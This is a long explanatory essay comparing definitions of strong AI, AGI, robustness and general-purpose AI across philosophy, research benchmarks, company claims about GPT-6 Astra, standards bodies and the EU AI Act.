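An archived version of Wikipedia's article *Weak AI* from March 2022 lists four definitions of strong AI: artificial general intelligence, human-level intelligence, superintelligence and artificial consciousness. Adding Searle's own sense and the mixtures gives six:

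| Sense of "strong AI" | What the machine must have | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Real understanding, from running the right program | Searle; *Philosophy of AI* |
| Consciousness | Consciousness and sentience | *Weak AI* |
| Breadth | Intelligence that it can apply to any problem | *Weak AI* |
| Human level | Intelligence similar to an average person's | *Weak AI* |
| Superintelligence | Intelligence far above an average person's | *Weak AI* |
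| Mixture | Broad ability together with an inner life | *Scientists in silico?*; *AI Narrative Breakdown* |

Understanding and consciousness have separate rows because Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding. Thirty years later he described its conclusion in terms of consciousness, but Cole notes that the original argument doesn't directly support that conclusion. Someone could believe that a program understands Chinese but feels nothing.

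The mixed sense causes confusion when a system has only some of the properties it combines. *Artificial Intelligence for Real Sustainability?* (2023) describes strong AI as having general and flexible intelligence and "perhaps even consciousness", and weak AI as able to do only highly specialised tasks. It classes every existing system as weak, including large language models, though even GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of task. A language model might still lack flexible intelligence or consciousness, but the reader can't tell from "weak" which of these it is supposed to lack.

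### The EU expert group and the international standard

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, set up by the European Commission, wrote a short paper to explain the terms in its ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. The group released a first version, *A Definition of AI* (2018), in December and the final one, *A Definition of AI* (2019), the following April. *A Definition of AI* (2018) has a paragraph headed "Narrow (or weak) and general (or strong) AI", which describes a general AI system as one that "can perform most activities that humans can do" and a narrow one as able to do one or a few specific tasks.

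Both descriptions are about ability. Searle was drawing a different distinction, and his paper appeared 25 years after the 1955 research proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence". Describing "weak and strong AI" as a different terminology from the early days of the field, as the paragraph does, makes it sound as if only the labels have changed.

The group then brings the mind back in the paragraph's last sentence by listing self-awareness among the capabilities that general AI needs. It gives no argument that a machine must be self-aware to do most of what people do. Perhaps the group meant only that the machine should track its own state, as a phone tracks its battery level, but a reader could easily take "self-awareness" to mean consciousness. The paper isn't law, and the group says there that it is giving its own opinion rather than the Commission's official position.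 It also calls its account of AI a "very crude oversimplification".

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published a vocabulary for the field in July 2022 as ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology*. Its clause "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI" suggests a move from one pair of terms to the other. It defines general AI as a system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance", without mentioning minds or people. Narrow AI focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem. A note warns that people often use "AGI" in a "stronger sense" (meaning only a more demanding one), for systems that can do every task a human can.

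ISO/IEC also state in the standard's introduction that words such as "understanding" and "learning" are not meant to attribute human qualities to AI systems, and their entry for "knowledge" specifies that the word doesn't imply understanding. A company could therefore follow the standard and describe its product as general AI that contains knowledge, without claiming that the product understands anything. A customer might still conclude that the product understands things if they had learned from the expert group's heading that "general" means "strong", and from a philosophy course that "strong" means having a mind.

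### What to ask when someone writes "strong AI"

Replacing the phrase with each of its main meanings makes it easier to see which one the evidence supports. For example, a company might announce that its new model is "a step towards strong AI" because it passed a law exam. "Strong AI" here could mean a machine that understands, or a machine that can do most of what people do. The exam result is some evidence of progress towards the second, but it supports the first only with an extra argument like Kurzweil's.

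If the claim is about ability, a reader should ask about breadth and level of performance separately. If the claim is about a mind, the reader should ask whether that means understanding or consciousness, and whether the program alone is supposed to be enough to produce it. The reader should also ask what "only weak AI" means, because it could mean that a system does just one task or that it understands nothing.

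A writer's reasons can also show which sense of "strong AI" they mean. Someone who cites the Chinese room to argue that strong AI is impossible is making a claim about understanding. The man in the room understands no Chinese, but his answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the argument gives no reason to expect a limit on what machines can do. It shouldn't reassure a government that is worried about AI taking over office jobs.

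## What does "general" mean in artificial general intelligence?

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) can be used without deciding whether machines have minds, but it doesn't specify how many kinds of task count as "general", how well a system has to do them, or whether learning new tasks matters more than doing familiar ones. Definitions of AGI differ on these points, so the same system can be AGI by one definition and not by another.

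### From research goal to company announcement

Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security that discussed fully automated military production and operations. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. His definition combined breadth with a human standard of performance.

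The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on only after the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg reintroduced it in 2002. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives two views of the term. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, says that researchers were frustrated with projects that mastered a single task, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else's work was frivolous. Some of that narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field.

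These researchers used "general" mainly to mean the opposite of "narrow". Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and he and the other pioneers expected machines to pass it.

The meaning shifted as companies adopted the term. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI later made AGI its stated goal. According to Mitchell, robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, so definitions of AGI narrowed from physical and cognitive tasks to cognitive tasks alone, then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Meanwhile, the expected level of performance rose. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious.

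Some companies barely mention breadth when they define AGI. In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, his working definition was an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, even if the app succeeds only briefly. An agent could meet this standard with one lucky product and be unable to do anything else. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

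### Performance in every possible environment

Legg and Marcus Hutter gave intelligence a mathematical definition in their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*. They started from an informal one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

Here π (pi) is the agent being tested. An environment μ (mu) is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that their total never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ, so complicated environments have a high K. The agent's score, Υ (upsilon), is the total across all environments in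 E.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. A perfect performance in the 10-bit environment adds as much to the score as perfect performances in 1,024 of the 20-bit ones. Some weighting of this kind is necessary because the sum covers infinitely many environments and could otherwise be infinite.

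A superhuman chess engine scores badly on this definition, since chess is one environment among infinitely many. But nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can find K for every environment. K also depends on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter don't say how high a score AGI requires, so their definition can rank systems in principle, but we can't use it to determine when AGI has arrived.

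The sum also mixes breadth with ability. Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼. An agent that gets all the possible reward in the simplest environment and none in the others scores 0.5, and so does an agent that gets half the possible reward in all three.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task by giving it enough training data or building the solution in, and the result shows little about how it would handle a new task. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. Leaving out some details, his formula is an average, over many tasks, of

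difficulty of generalising to the task ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

The numerator is larger when the task is less like anything the system has seen before. Suppose two people with the same background learn an unfamiliar card game. One plays well after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000. A test of skill at the end can't distinguish them, but the faster learner scores much higher on Chollet's measure.

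Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of benchmarks based on this idea. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system that knows no Polish could meet this definition if it could learn Polish as efficiently as people do. One that already speaks every language could still fall short if it needed far more practice than a person to learn a new board game.

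### Economic value

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To qualify, a system must do better than people at most of a very wide range of tasks, with little supervision. A system that writes excellent reports but needs a person to check every paragraph would probably not be autonomous enough.

"Most" is hard to apply without a way of counting. A system might beat people at all desk work but be unable to lift a box. Whether it does "most" valuable work could depend on whether one counts hours, wages or job titles. Rebecca Johnson, a researcher on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable also depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If nursing wages doubled, an unchanged system that can't nurse would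 be further from AGI. She also asks why economic value should set the standard for general intelligence, since it leaves out care and ethical judgement that nobody pays for.

OpenAI has another definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson finds it no clearer, because it doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools.

### Levels of performance and breadth

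The scale from Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, described earlier, also has a level below "competent" called "emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. On this scale, ChatGPT was already "emerging AGI" in 2023.

It therefore matters a lot whether someone says "AGI" or "competent AGI". Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update still described the emerging level as reached and the competent level as not. He also defends the comparison with skilled adults, because employers don't fill most jobs with people chosen at random.

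Morris and colleagues didn't specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must do before it counts as general rather than narrow. Morris told Scientific American that choosing the right tasks remains an active area of research. Until someone chooses them, two evaluators can use the same scale correctly and put the same system at different levels.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes the abilities to test from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which uses a century of test results to sort human cognitive abilities into broad groups.

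"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems on ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. Three cover acquired knowledge: mathematics, literacy and general knowledge. The other seven are reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both did much better in domains that rely on knowledge than in some basic ones, especially storing new long-term memories.

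The domains exclude physical skill, so a system could score 100% without being able to tie a shoelace. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the sixteen domains in one version of the theory, all of them physical or sensory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a framework for settling claims about AGI, adds that the Hendrycks definition doesn't require a system to act autonomously, whereas OpenAI's charter does.

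*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that the total is an ordinary average, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A system that is perfect in nine domains but can't store any long-term memories scores 90%. In a job, it would start each day without anything it had learned the day before. It wouldn't be AGI, because the definition requires it to match the adult across the whole profile. Describing it as "90% of the way to AGI" would be correct about its score but would give readers little idea of how much work remained.

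### Separating breadth from ability

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to measure breadth and ability separately in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They argue that no system with limited resources can solve every task, so they call a system general if it solves all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty.

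Suppose we give two systems a wide variety of tasks, spread evenly along a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10:

| | Success on easier tasks (0–5) | Success on harder tasks (5–10) | Total success |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| System B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Systems A and B both solve half the tasks. System A solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it. System B solves half of the easiest tasks and half of the hardest. For example, it might excel at mathematics and languages but fail at tasks involving pictures and sound.

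To calculate the metric, draw a graph of each system's success rate against difficulty. Capability is the area under the line, which is 5 × 1 = 5 for System A and 10 × 0.5 = 5 for System B. Then calculate the spread:

spread = √(2 × ∫ *h* × *s*(*h*) d*h* − capability²),

where *h* is the difficulty, *s*(*h*) is the success rate at that difficulty, and the integral ∫ adds up their product along the whole scale. For System A the integral is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. For System B it is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. Generality is 1 ÷ spread. System B's generality is 0.2, while System A's is infinite, because the difficulty of a task completely determines whether it succeeds.

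A system can be highly general without being very capable. One that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none above it also has a spread of zero, but its capability is only 1.

The result depends heavily on how one measures difficulty. Folding a shirt is easy for most people and hard for most robots, while multiplying ten-digit numbers is the reverse. If difficulty means the share of people who fail, a computer that multiplies perfectly but can't fold a shirt looks specialised. If it means the number of steps a computer needs, the same machine might look more general. The metric also doesn't distinguish a narrow system from an inconsistent one. System B would get the same score if it could attempt every kind of task but succeeded only half the time, at random.

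Some psychologists doubt that general intelligence exists. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the same qualities make them poor long-term planners. Her objection applies mainly to the idea of a single ability that handles everything. The generality metric doesn't require such an ability, because it depends on which tasks a system solves, regardless of how many abilities the system uses.

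### Did AGI arrive with GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told journalists that when people look back and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model". According to Information Age, he also said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Earlier that year, he had said he was "70 to 80% there", and described AGI as doing almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

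On 6 September, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) observed that he had dropped Brockman's hedge when describing a product, OpenAI's Astra, that Nvidia didn't build. Huang still had a commercial interest in Astra, because OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that the same post promoted another 400,000 processors, and that Huang had recently called the term "AGI" effectively meaningless.

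The main evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation checked that people could solve every game, and tested about 500 members of the public to see how many actions they needed. It then ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what information carries over between requests.

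| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed the older parts of long sessions, a process called compaction. Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning effort than at maximum effort without it. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

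The same effect had appeared in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own test with reasoning preserved and compaction switched on. Much of the coverage in September compared Astra's 99.9% with the older model's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses and that The Next Web had made the same mistake. The improvement was large with either setup, from 7.8% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 38.3% to 99.9% with reasoning preserved, although OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself.

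Critics disagreed about whether the adapter was fair. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web says it uses documented features available to any developer. Both could be right if anyone can use the features, but only with OpenAI's models. Chollet had said in July that general settings available to all users were acceptable but software designed for the benchmark was not. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter seems fair for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface.

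Neither score would settle the AGI question. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it later said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that the benchmark measures adaptive efficiency and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems), rather than all of human intelligence.

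### The wider evidence and its critics

The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on a test of automating business workflows. The society found no generally accepted test of AGI, and nobody had tried some of the proposed tests on Astra. For the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

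The comparison also depends on which system a claim is about. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem. It said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society notes that abilities shown by several systems together don't necessarily belong to any one of them. For example, a company with separate superhuman programs for chess, translation and driving would have three narrow systems and no general one.

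In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) praised it as a genuine advance, particularly for building symbolic models of the games, but said nobody knew how robust that ability was. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Three days later, he replied to Huang that the post contained "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

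Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up for a bet in 2024. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might manage one or two. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had co-written *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult. The objection is a good one, because the list includes Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, which very few well-educated adults make. Falling short of eight tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system is below an ordinary adult's level.

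Astra looked less impressive in independent tests than in OpenAI's. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index at launch, the same as the previous model, although the firm rebuilt the index the next day. Astra had improved at long knowledge tasks and gave fewer made-up answers, but it had become worse at customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. An average can stay the same while individual abilities change a lot, so breadth needs its own measure.

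### How the verdicts differ

Applied to Astra, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict possible | There is no threshold, and nobody can calculate the exact score |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Not shown | It learned one family of games efficiently, but the standard is any human skill |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Nobody has shown that it outperforms people at most valuable work |
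| Levels of AGI | Yes at the "emerging" level, disputed at "competent" | Earlier chatbots already counted as "emerging", and the tasks for "competent" are unspecified |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Not shown | The published scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Generality metric | No verdict | It measures a degree of generality, and calculating it needs results from varied tasks of known difficulty |
| Huang's billion-dollar app | Not shown | Nobody has pointed to an app that Astra created and turned into such a business |

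Of the demanding definitions, ARC Prize's is the one Astra comes closest to meeting. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But actions are only one measure of efficiency. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, while each of Astra's runs through the set cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge, and Astra had a great deal of it. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet first. ARC Prize reduces this advantage by inventing unfamiliar games that need only basic knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much Astra's training helped.

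GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of real work tasks from many occupations, would be the obvious evidence for the company's own definition. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported on 28 October that OpenAI had still not published a GDPval result for Astra. On Artificial Analysis's version of the test, which covers 44 occupations, Astra ranked well below its predecessor. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, but faster. Under the charter, working faster could count as outperforming him.

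Walsh's main objection matters under the generality metric. He told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If he is right, Astra resembles System B because it fails on easy tasks but solves some of the hardest mathematics problems in any benchmark. Those failures would count against its generality however well it did on the hard problems. But Walsh was making a prediction, and no one quoted in the dispute, including Walsh, presented a systematic test of it.

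By late October, OpenAI had shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested that it was "sort of" here. On the published evidence, Astra is a general system by the Levels of AGI scale, but nobody has shown that it meets any of the more demanding standards. Huang's unqualified statement was therefore unsupported, unless he meant a standard so low that earlier models had already met it.

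### Were the first language models already general?

Some researchers hold such a standard. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the language models of the time were AGI despite their many flaws. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and hard to use but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers improved on it vastly without needing to be a different kind of machine.

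They argue that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Developers train a model to predict the next word, but predicting what follows "17 × 3 =" takes arithmetic, and predicting what follows "The capital of Mongolia is" takes geography. Agüera y Arcas suggests to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. He accepts that people are different, since some patients lose their language after brain damage and can still do mathematics or play chess, but he sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in language models.

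This view is persuasive if "general" describes only the range of tasks that a system can attempt. Even GPT-3 was far broader than any chess engine. The "emerging AGI" level also gives the view some support, because it includes broad systems that perform at about the level of an unskilled person.

The claim that mastering language leads to every other ability is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol had an excellent command of ordinary language, but that clearly wasn't enough for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can solve. It scored 7.8%, or 38.3% when it could remember its own reasoning. Astra later did far better, partly by inventing a compact notation for the rules of each game, so perhaps language-like symbols help once a model is good enough at using them.

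Most of the definitions above also require human-level performance or human-level learning, and the 2023 models fell short of both in at least some areas. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can reasonably call those models general, but if they call them "AGI", many readers will assume the models could also do most things as well as a person.

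## What do "robust" and "general-purpose" mean in law and standards?

Lawmakers can regulate broadly capable models without deciding whether any of them is AGI. EU law does this with the category "general-purpose AI", which covers models that can perform many tasks, whether or not they match human performance. The meaning of "robust" is less settled. What it covers varies across several influential laws, principles and standards, and none of the definitions below includes a way to measure it.

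### Five official definitions of "robust"

Governments in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The EU's High-Level Expert Group, which equated "general" with "strong" in its paper on definitions, also wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (2019). ISO/IEC define robustness in the same vocabulary standard that defines general AI, and the US standards agency NIST defines it in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023). All of these documents are voluntary, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, is binding.

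| | What must hold up? | Against what? | Is there a measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Appropriate functioning, without unreasonable safety or security risks | Normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions | No |
| Ethics Guidelines | Intended behaviour, with as little unintended harm as possible | Changes in the surroundings, and people or machines that interfere | No, only questions for developers |
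| AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate level" of performance | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | No, but the Commission must encourage the development of measures |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | The system's level of performance | "Any circumstances" | No |
| NIST framework | The system's level of performance, and people's safety in unexpected settings | "A variety of circumstances" | No |

No AI system meets the standard of "any circumstances" if it is taken literally. NIST borrowed its wording from another ISO/IEC document, which uses "a variety of" instead of "any", and this version is very easy to meet. A face-recognition system that works equally well in daylight and office lighting meets it, even if the system fails in the dark.

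ISO/IEC also publish a series on testing, which began with *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021). A draft addition covers statistical methods. These documents describe ways to test a system, but someone still has to decide which circumstances matter and what result is good enough.

NIST introduces its definition with the phrase "robustness or generalizability", as if the two were the same, although a model can generalise to new cases without coping with changed conditions. The definition also covers unanticipated uses. If a hospital buys a chatbot for booking appointments and patients start asking it about drug doses, NIST wants the chatbot to minimise harm, which it could do by refusing to answer. But a hurried reader could take "generalizability" to mean that a robust chatbot can advise on drug doses too.

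The Ethics Guidelines require AI to be robust in a technical and a social sense. Social robustness means taking proper account of the setting in which people use the system. A program that detects benefit fraud might give stable scores in every technical test and still do a lot of harm if officials stopped people's payments without checking its results. The Guidelines also count accuracy as part of technical robustness, whereas the AI Act lists accuracy and robustness separately. A supplier's promise of "technical robustness" could therefore include accuracy as the Guidelines use the term, but not as the Act does.

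### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, and systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, hiring and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system and its surroundings.

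A provider can meet the robustness requirement partly through backup and fail-safe plans. For example, an AI system might use a camera to control a lift's doors. If the camera breaks and the doors stay open until an engineer arrives, the lift's performance falls to zero, as does its score on Rabanser and colleagues' robustness ratio. Under Article 15, this safe stop still counts towards the system's robustness.

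Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare the wording of Article 15 with the technical literature. They read "robustness" as covering accidental problems, such as distribution shift, and "cybersecurity" as covering deliberate attacks. The Article mentions adversarial examples only under cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability to work as intended when people try to get around its safeguards, although it discusses accidental failures elsewhere. The difference is mostly in the labels, because Article 15 requires protection against attacks either way. But an engineer who reads only the Article's paragraph on robustness, which covers errors and faults, would miss the requirements on attacks.

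Nolte and colleagues also point out that Article 15 doesn't make clear what level of robustness is appropriate or how to measure it. For accuracy, the provider (usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) must at least declare the level and the metric in the instructions. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness too, but doesn't specify a metric. One provider of hiring software could report how much accuracy drops when CVs have an unusual layout, while a competitor reports how often its system crashes. An employer couldn't use these figures to decide which system is more robust.

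"As resilient as possible" also differs from "appropriate" as a standard. Suppose a provider could make a medical scanner better at reading blurred images by making it slightly worse at reading clear ones. "As resilient as possible" seems to favour the change, while an "appropriate" balance of accuracy and robustness might not. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a requirement should specify robustness "of what" and "to what", which are much like Freiesleben and Grote's target and modifier.

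### The unfinished European standards

The missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Providers don't have to use them. But once the Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists ten subjects and treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

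The standards bodies first put accuracy and robustness in a single draft, prEN 18229-2, which was open for comment at Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2025), until 6 January 2026. They have since split the draft, and accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, while robustness is Part 5. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the Part 5 project to 4 August 2026. Part 2 now covers transparency, though DIN still lists it under the title "Accuracy and robustness" with a summary that mentions only transparency.

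A different draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples. It went out for comment in May 2026. The standards bodies have divided the subject as Nolte and colleagues do. A provider that follows only the robustness standard could still be unprepared for deliberate attacks.

CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies in charge of this work, have tried to speed it up. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced that a standard with enough support at the comment stage could skip the final vote, with any comments left for the next version. The quality management standard was about to enter the comment stage at the time, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists it as published by July 2026. At that speed, the robustness standard could be ready before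 the hiring rules apply in December 2027, but it must first reach the comment stage, and the Commission has to review it afterwards. The process has also drawn criticism, with the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) calling for more openness about how the bodies write these standards.

In the meantime, providers have to rely on non-binding advice. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers a robustness guide that refers readers to the old joint draft. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns Article 15 into practical tests. Stress tests expose the system to extreme loads or rare cases, drift detection checks whether incoming data has changed, and "chaos engineering" deliberately causes faults under controlled conditions. Even after running all these tests, a provider might not know how much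 failure the law allows.

### What makes a model "general-purpose"

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many different products. It excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must do them to be competent.

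In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission therefore added a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Developers typically use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data.

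The rule has exceptions. The guidelines give the example of a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech. It produces text, but its range of tasks is too narrow to count as general-purpose. A model that only plays chess doesn't qualify either, even if it plays better than any human.

For an ordinary language model, a common estimate of training compute is

6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

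where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³.

GPT-3 would therefore meet the Commission's rule of thumb, despite its weak arithmetic. It would probably count as a general-purpose AI model if a company released it in the EU today.

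The Act has a separate category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm that could spread widely through the products built on them. A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the Commission's figure for general-purpose models. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

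This category doesn't require human-level ability either, because it compares models with other models. Even if every model were worse than people at every task, the best ones could still have "high-impact capabilities".

Compute is an imperfect proxy for ability, since a badly designed model could use a huge amount and learn little. Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, describes how US export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times in a decade. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, which should make updates easier, but someone still has to notice when the threshold no longer covers the right models.

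### Different duties for models and systems

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

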